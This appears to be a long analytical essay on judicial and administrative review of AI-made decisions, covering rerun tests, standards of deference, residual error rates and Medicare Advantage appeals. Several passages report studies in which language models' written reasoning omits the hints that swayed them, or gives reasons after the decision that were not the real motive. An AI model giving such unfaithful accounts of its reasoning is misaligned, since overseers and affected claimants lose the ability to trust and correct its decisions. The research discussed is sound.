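Newer models can be very consistent when the law is clear. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) reused an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the legally correct answer in all 200 of their runs, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong so often, because one of the legal standards arguably allowed either answer.

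Testing whether a mistake changed the result cannot show that the result was right, because a model can be consistently wrong. In half of the scenarios, the correct law was the law of the state where the accident happened. GPT-4.1 got all of these wrong, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. If a lawyer's brief had misstated the rule in the same way, correcting the brief might have changed nothing, and the misstatement would have counted as harmless.

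Most of the variation occurs in close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that graded other models' answers changed their verdicts about 14 percent of the time on average, but the verdicts never changed on many questions and were split almost evenly on others. The rerun test still works because the interval already allows for this variation.

Rewording is a bigger problem, because repeating one prompt 100 times doesn't show how the model would respond to a different wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device is a car accessory, and worded each question nine ways. A model's answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Most of the models were small or old, and some wordings contained double negatives that confuse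 people too. But *JudgeSense* (2026) also found, across 25 models, that rewording a request reduced agreement more than repeating it did.

A lawyer could try different wordings of the prompt until the gap disappeared. To prevent that, the two sides should agree on several wordings before anyone sees a result, then run both versions of the file under each. The original wording deserves the most weight because it produced the actual decision. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that an AI interpretation of a legal text is unreliable if small changes to the prompt reverse it. A gap that appears under only one wording deserves similar suspicion.

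### Why reading the model's reasons is not enough

Reading the model's written reasoning would be quicker. If it never mentions the woman's supposed job, the agency might argue that the false sentence had no effect.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether the steps that reasoning models write out before they answer reveal what influenced the answer. He planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 models. When a hint changed the answer, the written steps acknowledged it in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87 percent of the written steps but only 29 percent of the final answers. An agency that keeps only the final answer could therefore lose most of the evidence of what influenced it.

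*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can reflect what drove an answer without mentioning the hint. That is a fair criticism of how researchers score honesty, but the agency still cannot use reasoning that leaves out the job to prove that the false sentence was harmless.

An error can also keep its influence after someone deletes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a model exam questions 100 times with a hint about what a professor believed and 100 times without it. They then took reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model tended to give the hinted answer.

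A rerun therefore has to start from a point before the error. If the agency corrects the summary but keeps notes the model wrote after reading the false version, the test will probably understate the error's effect.

### Models that no longer exist

The test also fails if the agency can no longer run the same model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change their systems without notice, which alters the outputs over time. Even researchers sometimes lose track of the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version for its main runs and did not log which one answered. A separate check that day recorded the same version for all 2,250 requests, so the omission probably did little harm, but an agency defending a denial from two years ago would have no such check.

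A successor or a similar model is a poor substitute for the original model. When Yao and colleagues switched the recorded decisions from denial to approval, Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate rose by 28 percentage points, but they detected no increase in Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company. If the original model is gone, nobody can measure the mistake's effect properly. The agency chose the model and kept the records, so it should bear the cost of a fresh decision, as with a secret risk score.

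### The official who has already read the draft

In many institutions the model only makes a recommendation and an official signs the decision. The rerun then measures the effect on the recommendation, which is usually larger than the effect on the final result.

Suppose officials deny 90 percent of claims when the model recommends denial and 30 percent when it recommends approval. The false sentence makes a recommendation of denial 25 points more likely, so it raises final denials by 25 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 15 points, from 63 to 78 percent. These rates are averages across officials, and the official who signed the decision might have ignored the recommendation or relied on it completely.

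She cannot decide again as if she had never read it. The pasted reasoning in Macar and colleagues' experiment is a loose parallel, except that a model can start again from a clean file. The agency could recruit other officials and show each of them one version, as the mock-juror study did with trial summaries. It would need about 140 officials per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point effect. That might be worthwhile if the fault affects thousands of claims, but hardly if it affects only one.

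### Which errors the test can measure

The test works best when the mistake is in something the model read.

| AI error | What to change | Can a rerun measure the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case or false fact in the file | Remove or replace it | Yes |
| Omitted document | Add it | Yes, once someone notices the omission |
| Wrong face match or risk score | Replace it with the correct result | Yes for a model that used it, but not for a detective who saw it |
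| System-wide error | Correct the rule or data, then rerun a sample of cases | Yes, for the sample |
| Mistake in the model's own reasoning | Restart the reasoning just before the mistake | Partly |
| Draft that an official signed unread | Nothing | No, because the official made no decision to compare |

Mistakes in the model's own reasoning are harder to test because there is no false document to correct. Macar and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue. The deleted idea often came back a few lines later, so they had to repeat the process until it no longer appeared. When they instead inserted sentences they had written themselves, the effects were small and unstable. An institution that tried to fix the reasoning by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that a mistake was harmless.

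None of this is possible without records from the time of the decision. An institution should keep:

- the exact model version, its settings and the date
- the complete input, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, in their original order
- every message, if an official argued with the model. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine models used as graders changed their verdicts 25 to 71 percent of the time under scripted pushback
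- the raw output, including any reasoning text that the vendor makes available
- the official's changes to the draft

It also needs continued access to the model. It can store its own copy if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, or sign a contract that obliges the vendor to keep the old version running. The records and the access should last as long as anyone can still challenge the decision. The records will contain medical and financial details, so keeping them for years carries a privacy risk.

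The official could also write down a provisional decision before she opens the AI draft, so that a reviewer can later compare it with the one she signed.

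## How much a reviewer should defer to an AI's decision

A court must conclude that someone made a mistake before it asks whether the mistake mattered. The standard of review sets how sure the court must be. A strict standard lets the reviewer substitute her own view, while a lenient one requires her to defer, which means letting a decision stand even though she might have decided otherwise. American courts developed these standards to review decisions by judges and officials, and nobody has settled how much deference an AI system's decision should get.

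### Five standards, from strict to lenient

| Standard | What it usually covers | What the reviewer asks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review (*de novo*) | Questions of law | What is the right answer? | A judge rules that a law on "vehicles" covers bicycles. The appeal judges read the law for themselves. |
| Clear error | A judge's findings of fact | Am I firmly convinced that this is a mistake? | A judge believes the witness who saw a red light over the one who saw green. The finding stands. |
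| Abuse of discretion | Choices the law leaves to a judge | Was this choice outside the permitted range? | A judge gives a lawyer one extra week instead of two. The choice stands. |
| Substantial evidence | An agency's findings after a formal hearing | Could a reasonable person find this on the evidence in the file? | An agency believes one of two qualified accountants. The finding stands. |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Most other agency decisions | Did the agency consider what mattered and explain itself rationally? | An agency closes a bridge without reading its engineers' report. The decision falls. |

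The ranking of these standards is approximate. Abuse of discretion applies to a judge's choices rather than to findings of fact, and a judge who gets the law wrong automatically abuses her discretion, so part of that review is strict. The California judges in *H.C. v. Contreras* could therefore reverse under a standard that sounds lenient.

The leading case on clear error is *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*. A trial judge found that the city had refused to hire a woman because of her sex. She was the best qualified candidate, and the hiring committee had asked only her how her spouse would feel about the job. The appeal court read the evidence differently and reversed. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the finding, holding that appeal judges may not overturn a plausible account of the evidence just because they would have weighed it another way.

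Courts give agencies slightly more room than they give trial judges. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which an appeal court had used the clear error standard to overturn the patent office's refusal of a computer security patent. The justices told the appeal court to use the more lenient agency standards, but admitted that the difference is so fine that they could find no other case in which it had changed the result. In 2001 the appeal court applied the lenient standard and still ruled against the patent office, because the office had relied on what it considered basic knowledge instead of evidence in the file.

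### One disability claim

Suppose a woman's claim for disability benefits depends on how long she can stand at work. Her doctor, who has treated her for six years, writes that she can stand for two hours a day, and her physiotherapist's notes support this. A doctor who examined her once for the agency writes that she can stand for six hours. The agency's AI system also finds that she can stand for six hours, and the agency denies the claim. Assume that the correct figure is two hours.

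Under fresh review, the reviewer reads the three documents, probably finds that she can stand for two hours, and corrects the mistake. Under clear error review, the reviewer might or might not correct it. The physiotherapist's notes might firmly convince the reviewer that the finding is wrong, but two doctors disagree, so many reviewers would call the finding plausible and leave it unchanged.

A reviewer applying the substantial evidence standard would leave the mistake uncorrected, because a reasonable person could believe the examining doctor. Congress chose this standard for reviewing Social Security disability findings.

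Under the arbitrary and capricious standard, the result depends on the explanation. The reviewer would uphold the mistaken finding if the decision gives a sensible reason for preferring the examining doctor, but would overturn it if the decision never mentions the woman's own doctor. The abuse of discretion standard does not apply to the finding, but it would apply if the system had refused her an extra week to send in the physiotherapist's notes.

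Suppose instead that the AI system took the six hours from another patient's chart, and nothing in the woman's own file supports that figure. A reviewer who opens her file would reject the finding under every standard.

The choice of review standard matters most for mistakes that look reasonable. This is a problem for AI because language models write plausible text even when they are wrong. Lenient review would catch some obvious fabrications but let through many errors that even a careful reader would find hard to spot.

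If the AI system wrongly writes in a summary that she can stand for six hours, and the reviewer treats the summary as part of the evidence, the mistake is used as evidence that it is correct. The 2001 patent ruling suggests that a finding should rest on a document that existed before the AI system read the file, not on a summary the system wrote or on general knowledge from its training.

### How often appeal courts reverse

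Federal appeals courts overturn few decisions. In the year to September 30, 2025, they reversed 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. The rate was 11.5 percent for private civil cases, 7.5 percent for criminal cases and 6.2 percent for cases that came directly from agencies, which excludes Social Security claims because those go to a trial court first. *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione, 2016) put the overall rate ten years earlier at a similar 8.6 percent.

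These figures are by type of case. U.S. Courts does not publish reversal rates by standard of review, and a single appeal can involve several standards. Under the same standards, the First Circuit in New England reversed 34 percent of its agency cases (20 of 59), while the Ninth Circuit in the West reversed only 4 percent (54 of 1,256). The mix of cases must explain much of that gap, so the low agency figure is not clear evidence of lenient review.

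One unusual group can also distort the totals. The appeal court in Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of its 176 criminal cases, probably because President Trump had pardoned the people convicted over the January 6 Capitol attack while their appeals were pending. Without that court, the national reversal rate for criminal cases drops from 7.5 to 5.4 percent.

Reversal rates also depend on how partial reversals are counted. U.S. Courts counts a partly reversed decision as affirmed. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for December 2025 February 2026* counts partial reversals separately for the main type of patent challenge, where the appeal court has rejected the patent board's decision entirely in 12 percent of cases and partly in another 10 percent.

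Reversal rates are a poor measure of how often lower courts err, mainly because the cases reviewed are not a representative sample. People who pay their own lawyers tend to drop weak appeals, while a convicted defendant with a free lawyer has little to lose by appealing. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, often because lower courts disagree. It reversed 74.6 percent of the decisions it reviewed in the term that began in October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*, but that doesn't mean three quarters of all lower court rulings are wrong.

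If an agency reported that courts overturn only 6 percent of its AI decisions, that would be very weak evidence that the decisions are accurate. The rate could be that low simply because courts review them leniently, or because claimants cannot afford to appeal.

### Do the reasons for deference apply to AI?

Judges usually give four reasons for deferring: the first decision-maker saw the witnesses, has expertise, has legal authority to decide, and has already done work that would be wasteful to repeat.

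An AI system that reads a file has no evidence that the reviewer cannot also see. If the agency held a hearing and the system worked from a transcript, it has less information about the witnesses than the official who was in the room. Firsthand observation is therefore no reason to defer to the system on facts, or on discretionary choices that depend on meeting people, such as where a child should live. It was never much of a reason to defer on questions of law.

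Expertise is a more promising reason to defer, at least on facts. A system with a good record of reading X-rays or long medical files may deserve some trust, as an experienced judge does. But courts assume a judge's expertise from her job, whereas an AI system's has to be shown by tests on the same kind of case. In the experiment on car accident law, GPT-4.1 always got one state's rule wrong, but it would look competent to anyone who tested it only on the other state's.

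In discretionary decisions such as sentencing, it is hard to say what counts as expertise. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that language models chose with the average sentence that human judges chose. All the models stayed closer to the average than the judges did. According to the study, nobody knows the correct sentence, and the average is only a minimal benchmark. Staying near it reduces the risk that two similar defendants get very different sentences, but doesn't help if the average is too harsh. A judge who departs from the average may also have noticed something about the defendant that the others missed.

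Authority is the one reason for deference that does not apply to AI. A legislature gives trial judges and agencies the power to decide, but it has given AI systems none. On questions of law, even that authority no longer guarantees deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive, and they still defer to its findings of fact.

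If judges need not accept an agency's reading of a law that Congress put it in charge of, they have no reason to accept a reading from the agency's software. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that AI models are unreliable guides to what words mean because private interests shape them. A company could in principle train a model to give readings that favor the company, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

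Deferring to a trial court avoids repeating a trial that may have taken three weeks. An AI system may have needed only a minute to read the file, so a fresh decision wastes almost none of its work. But deference also saves the reviewer's time. If she has to read 800 pages for every complaint, claimants will wait longer, and some will lose their homes in the meantime. That is a decent argument for deference in small claims that the agency can pay later with interest, but a poor one when the decision is to deport someone or withdraw life support.

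### What happened when AI decided the same cases as judges

The best evidence on AI as a first decider comes from two experiments by Posner and Saran. In *Judge AI* (2026), first posted in January 2025, they reran a study in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The original researchers varied whether the precedent favored upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant had expressed deep regret or publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

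Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so the model worked from its own summaries.

When the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. The judges did so only about 40 percent of the time, and law students in a follow-up study did so about 91 percent of the time. Overall, GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and ignored the remorse, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Of the six other models Posner and Saran tried, only GPT-4.1 decided more like the judges than like the students.

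*Judge AI* does not give an error rate in the ordinary sense, because the judges could lawfully reject the precedent. Posner and Saran counted a decision as an error only if it contradicted the decider's own explanation. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then reversed it. GPT-4o made no such error in 100 runs. But the judges had only an hour, and three errors is a small number.

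*Silicon Formalism*, which a journal accepted in October 2026, has a clearer benchmark. In the car accident case, an injured passenger would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law but $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such awards. An answer counted as an error if it applied the wrong state's law. Wyoming judges had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota judges had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the original researchers took to mean the state where both people lived.

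| Decider | Error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| o4-mini | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% |
| 61 federal judges | 48% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Of the judges' 29 "errors", 26 arose under South Dakota's vaguer standard, where Posner and Saran suspect the law may have allowed either answer. Only 22 of 48 judges gave the expected answer under that standard, compared with 10 of 13 under Wyoming's clear rule.

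But the written opinions show that 14 of those 26 judges made a plain mistake by looking at where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit instead of the accident. If only these 14 mistakes and the three Wyoming departures count as errors, the judges' error rate is about 28 percent, still far worse than GPT-5's.

Some of the remaining departures may reflect a sense of justice. The judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent in the expected answers, and two Wyoming judges openly cited public policy to avoid it. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. A decider that followed the rules perfectly would have applied the law correctly as it then stood, but would not have helped change it.

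In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless the students are also better judges than the professionals. This assumes that the professionals departed from precedent out of wisdom. Some may have, but they also upheld convictions more often when the precedent favored reversal than when it favored conviction. That pattern is hard to explain as either wisdom or sympathy, though with so few judges it could be chance.

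In both experiments the facts were largely settled in advance, so the models mainly had to apply the law. Appeal courts review that kind of work afresh even when a human judge has done it. The most impressive evidence of AI accuracy therefore comes from the area where reviewers defer least, and it is weak evidence of how well an AI would weigh two doctors' reports.

### Reasons written after the result

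A court must also follow the *Chenery* rule, which allows it to uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. In the 1943 case behind the rule, managers of a utility company had bought its shares while planning its reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them profit, relying on principles of fairness from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court decided that those rulings did not support the refusal and sent the case back without considering whether another reason could justify it. The commission then reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

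*Chenery* bars an agency's lawyers from inventing better reasons for a decision once someone sues. AI makes it harder to tell when a reason comes too late. Suppose one model scores a disability claim, and a second model that had no part in the scoring writes the letter explaining the denial. The explanation looks acceptable because it arrives with the decision, but in substance the second model has invented reasons for a decision already made, which *Chenery* forbids the lawyers to do.

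The same can happen inside one model. The instructions for GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* asked for the decision and then a one-paragraph rationale. GPT-5 works through a problem before it answers, but a model without that step would commit itself to "Kansas" before it had written any of the justification. Posner said in a 2026 lecture that the reasons AI systems give may not be what motivates their decisions, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

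The reasons people give have this weakness too. The defendant's remorse appeared to sway the judges in the war crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it. Courts accept this and rarely question officials about their actual reasons, though they make exceptions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the record suggested that officials had decided to add a citizenship question to the census before looking for a reason, and the Supreme Court sent the decision back.

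An AI system's logs could routinely provide that sort of record. If they prove that the agency generated its reasons after the result, a court could fairly disregard those reasons. The agency could also test a stated reason by rerunning the model. If the reason in the letter is that the woman can stand for six hours, the agency can change six to two in the file. If the model still denies the claim just as often, the stated reason was not the real one.

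### Does accuracy earn deference?

One reason to defer to an AI system is that it may be more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose an AI system gets a yes-or-no finding right in 95 percent of claims and a human reviewer gets it right in 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 140 of every 1,000 claims, and the AI system will be right in 95 of those and the reviewer in 45. If the reviewer always imposes her own view, there will be 100 wrong findings, compared with 50 if she always defers to the AI system.

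Suppose instead that the reviewer overturns a finding only when she is firmly convinced that it is wrong, and that she then corrects 20 of the system's mistakes and spoils 10 of its correct findings. Then 40 wrong findings remain, fewer than either would have made alone. This matters to anyone who cares mainly about claimants getting what the law promises them, because a person who wrongly loses her benefits is no better off if a human made the mistake.

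Because 95 percent is an average, the system may still get one type of claim wrong nearly every time. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) finds that common law courts understand reliability as accuracy in the particular case, which the opposing parties test, while Chinese courts put more weight on the reliability of the system as a whole. An average is evidence of reliability in the Chinese sense.

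The usual measures of accuracy can also overstate an AI's skill. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found this in *Predicting the Court*, which tested four models on a full term of Supreme Court cases. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions, which a model can learn without analyzing the case.

Others hold that accuracy is irrelevant, because deference is a way of respecting who has the power to decide. Reviewers defer to a trial judge rather than to a brilliant law professor who would decide cases better, because the judge holds the office and can face discipline, or in some states an election, if she abuses it. Courts take this authority seriously, as in *Nguyen*, where a competent judge lacked the legal authority to sit. Posner said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

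This position is weakest when an official signs findings that an AI drafted. In *Anderson*, the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of judges copying such drafts but refused to review the findings more strictly. If the same rule covers AI drafts, an official could secure full deference for a machine's finding by signing it. But the judge in *Anderson* had announced his own conclusions before the lawyer wrote anything, and the other side had a chance to respond. Both safeguards are missing when an official signs an AI draft unread.

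Some positions fall in between. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding small disputes that call for mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing its decisions much as they now review an agency's.

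The two sides are partly talking about different things, since accuracy is a reason to find a decision persuasive, while authority is a reason to accept even an unpersuasive one. *Loper Bright* separates these for agencies that interpret statutes. Reviewers could do the same for AI systems that find facts by treating the system's finding like the opinion of a well-tested expert witness, and deferring only to findings that an official can be shown to have reached herself.

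In the disability claim, if the agency's records show that an official weighed the two doctors' reports, the reviewer should probably accept the finding that the woman can stand for six hours, even if the reviewer has doubts. If only the AI system weighed them, the reviewer should decide afresh how long the woman can stand, giving the system's answer more or less weight depending on how reliable it has been when medical reports conflict.

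## How many errors survive several layers of review

Even a reviewer who decides every case afresh can correct only the decisions that reach her. Most wrong decisions are never reviewed, so an institution's final accuracy depends on who complains as well as on how carefully its reviewers work.

### The residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of all decisions that are still wrong after every layer of review. With one layer of appeals, it depends on three numbers:

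- *e*, the share of first decisions that are wrong
- *a*, the share of those wrong decisions that someone appeals
- *d*, the share of the appealed wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects

Appeals correct a fraction *ad* of the wrong decisions and leave the rest, so the residual error rate is *e*(1 − *ad*).

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 percent of them, or 5,000, wrong. If people appeal 12 percent of the wrong decisions, 600 reach a reviewer. A reviewer who corrects 80 percent of those fixes 480. The other 4,520 errors remain, so appeals have cut the error rate from 5 percent to 4.52 percent.

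Better reviewers would barely help this agency. Even if they corrected every wrong decision they saw, 4,400 others would remain. If people appealed twice as many of the wrong decisions, the same reviewers would leave 4,040 uncorrected.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own by overturning decisions that were right. If people appeal a share *b* of the correct decisions and reviewers wrongly overturn a share *f* of those, the full formula is

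*e*(1 − *ad*) + (1 − *e*)*bf*.

Suppose people appeal 2 percent of the agency's 95,000 correct decisions, and reviewers mistakenly overturn 5 percent of those 1,900 decisions. That adds 95 errors, for a total of 4,615.

The added errors are minor here because few correct decisions get reviewed, but they matter much more if someone checks every decision. Suppose an AI system gets 1,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, and a human reviews all 100,000, corrects 80 percent of the errors and overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions. She fixes 800 mistakes and makes 1,980 new ones, so the agency ends up with 2,180 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as it started with. Checking everything reduces errors only if the reviewer rarely overturns a correct decision.

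### Two checkers who miss the same errors

Many institutions check a decision more than once before it takes effect. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no more or less likely to be missed by the other, 4 percent of errors (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both.

Usually they are not independent. Two people with the same training, or two AI models that learned from similar text, tend to overlook the same things. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

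*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

The first checker misses 1,000 of the agency's 5,000 errors. An independent second checker would catch 800 of those, leaving 200, but the correlated one would catch only 400, leaving 600. Either second checker would catch 80 percent of errors when tested alone, so an agency that wants to know how much its second check helps has to give its two checkers the same cases and compare what they miss.

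More checkers may not solve the problem. These figures could arise if one error in nine were invisible to every checker and each checker independently missed 10 percent of the others. A third checker would then reduce the surviving share only from 12 to 11.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if all the checkers' misses were independent. Because of the invisible errors, no number of checkers could bring the share below 11.1 percent.

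Reviewers who read only an AI summary cannot see what it omits, and even the fake citations in *Payne* got past both a prosecutor and a trial judge. A check that uses different information, such as a call to the claimant's doctor, is likely to catch more errors than another reading of the same page.

### Why wronged people should appeal more often

The formula treats *a* as a fixed number, but it depends on people's choices. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic argument for relying on those choices. Making every trial more accurate costs money in every case, whereas an appeal costs money only when someone brings one. Losing litigants often know whether the court made a mistake, and those who know they were wronged have more reason to appeal. Appeals can therefore find errors cheaply by using information litigants already have.

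*Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (Shavell, 1996) gives the exact condition under which everyone with a wrong decision appeals and no one else does. Let *Rc* be a person's expected gain from appealing a wrong decision, *Rn* the expected gain from appealing a correct one, and *c* the cost of appealing. The condition is *Rc* > *c* > *Rn*.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for two patients to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If a wrongly refused patient has an 80 percent chance of winning an appeal, her expected gain is $12,800. If a correctly refused patient has a 10 percent chance, her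 expected gain is $1,600. If the expense, time and stress of an appeal are equivalent to losing $4,000, only the wrongly refused patient appeals.

In Shavell's model, the government can also charge a fee if appealing costs too little or offer a subsidy if it costs too much. If an appeal cost $1,000, both patients would appeal, and a $2,000 fee would deter the one with the weak case. If it cost $15,000, neither would appeal, and a $5,000 subsidy would lead only the patient the insurer had wronged to do so.

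This works only if patients know whether the insurer was wrong to refuse them. Suppose a refusal is based on a false sentence in an AI summary that the patient has never seen. She can't tell her case from one that the insurer rightly refused. If both patients guess that they have a 20 percent chance of winning, an appeal is worth $3,200 to each, and neither would pay $4,000 for it. With a $1,000 subsidy, both would appeal. No fee or subsidy can separate patients who have the same belief about their chances, so the insurer would have to show her the summary.

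The model works less well when people are poor or pessimistic, even if the error is visible. A subsidy can help someone who cannot afford a lawyer, but not someone who wrongly believes she is bound to lose. In Hylton and Kim (2026), *The Economics of Appeals*, appeal courts correct few errors if the parties are pessimistic enough about their prospects.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only wronged people appealed, a sensible judge would realize this and rule for everyone who appealed. People with weak cases would then appeal too, and an appeal alone would no longer be evidence of an error. Shavell replied that appeal judges should base their decisions on what happened at trial and ignore the fact that someone appealed. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge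 to cite that fact as a reason.

Appeals may also change how people make the first decision. In Shavell (2006), *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, a biased decision-maker keeps each decision just close enough to the correct one that nobody finds it worthwhile to appeal. If an appeal costs $4,000, he can underpay a claimant by up to $4,000 without provoking one. An agency could therefore have no appeals and still shortchange thousands of people. Review might also make first decision-makers lazier. Feess and Sarel compare the trial judge to someone typing with auto-correct, who may wonder how much care to take when something else will fix the mistakes.

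Shavell adds that where only one side can appeal, as with claims to the US Social Security Administration, nobody appeals the errors in that side's favor. If half of an agency's 5,000 wrong decisions are undeserved approvals, 2,500 errors would remain even if every wrongly denied claimant appealed and won. Random checks can find these errors and those that claimants can't see, but staff must also spend time reviewing many correct decisions.

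### Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare. They require prior authorization, meaning approval before they will pay, for many expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures:

| Stage | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
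| Requests decided | | 52.8 million |
| Refused in full or in part | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Appealed | 11.5% of refusals | 470,000 |
| Refusal fully or partly overturned | 80.7% of appeals | 380,000 |

More than 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. KFF, a health policy research organization, has no data on how many of them were wrong. If more than about one in ten were, appeals left more mistakes in place than they corrected, even if all 380,000 reversals corrected mistakes.

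KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower reversal rate of 67 percent for 2025. That figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so the fall from 80.7 percent may not be real. The new rules also let insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received.

Other types of insurance had lower reversal rates in 2025, at 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and 43 percent in the federally run Affordable Care Act marketplace. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this makes insurers consider appeals more carefully. Shavell's 2006 model predicts the same effect, because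 reviewers at each level decide with the next level in mind.

The HHS inspector general also examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of those. In Schwartz's version of the model, nearly all patients with a 95 percent chance of winning a nursing stay would appeal. Most of these patients did not, presumably because they were ill or did not know how good the odds were.

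### What a high reversal rate can mean

A high reversal rate is as hard to interpret as the low rates in the federal appeals courts. The table shows three hypothetical insurers that each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and overturn 80 refusals.

| Why the reversal rate is 80 percent | Wrong refusals at first | Appeals against wrong / correct refusals | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
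| Bad first decisions | 800 | 80 / 20 | 720 |
| Selective appeals | 100 | 80 / 20 | 20 |
| Careless review | 100 | 10 / 90 | 160 |

The insurer with bad first decisions gets most refusals wrong, and its patients appeal one refusal in ten regardless of merit. At the insurer with selective appeals, most wrongly refused patients appeal and almost nobody else does, as Shavell hoped. Reviewers at both insurers make no mistakes. At the insurer with careless review, reviewers overturn all 10 of the wrong refusals that patients appeal but also 70 correct ones, so 90 wrong refusals and 70 wrong approvals remain.

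Good review also raises the reversal rate. If reviewers at the first two insurers had caught only 20 of the 80 errors they reviewed, the reversal rate would have been 20 percent, and the insurers would have looked more accurate. Punishing an institution for its reversals therefore gives it a reason to reject valid appeals.

Some reversals also reflect new information. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer's first decision could have been correct given the file it had, even though the patient needed the care.

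To tell these explanations apart, an insurer would need independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general's figures make bad first decisions look likely for at least some insurers, but selective appeals could also produce a 95 percent reversal rate. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), insurers overturned a much smaller share of appealed refusals for two other kinds of care that often follow a hospital stay: 36 percent for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation.

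### The nH Predict lawsuit

About half of the skilled nursing requests that the inspector general examined went through naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns. NaviHealth refused 14 percent of the requests it handled, while insurers that decided for themselves refused 11 percent. Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's refusals on appeal.

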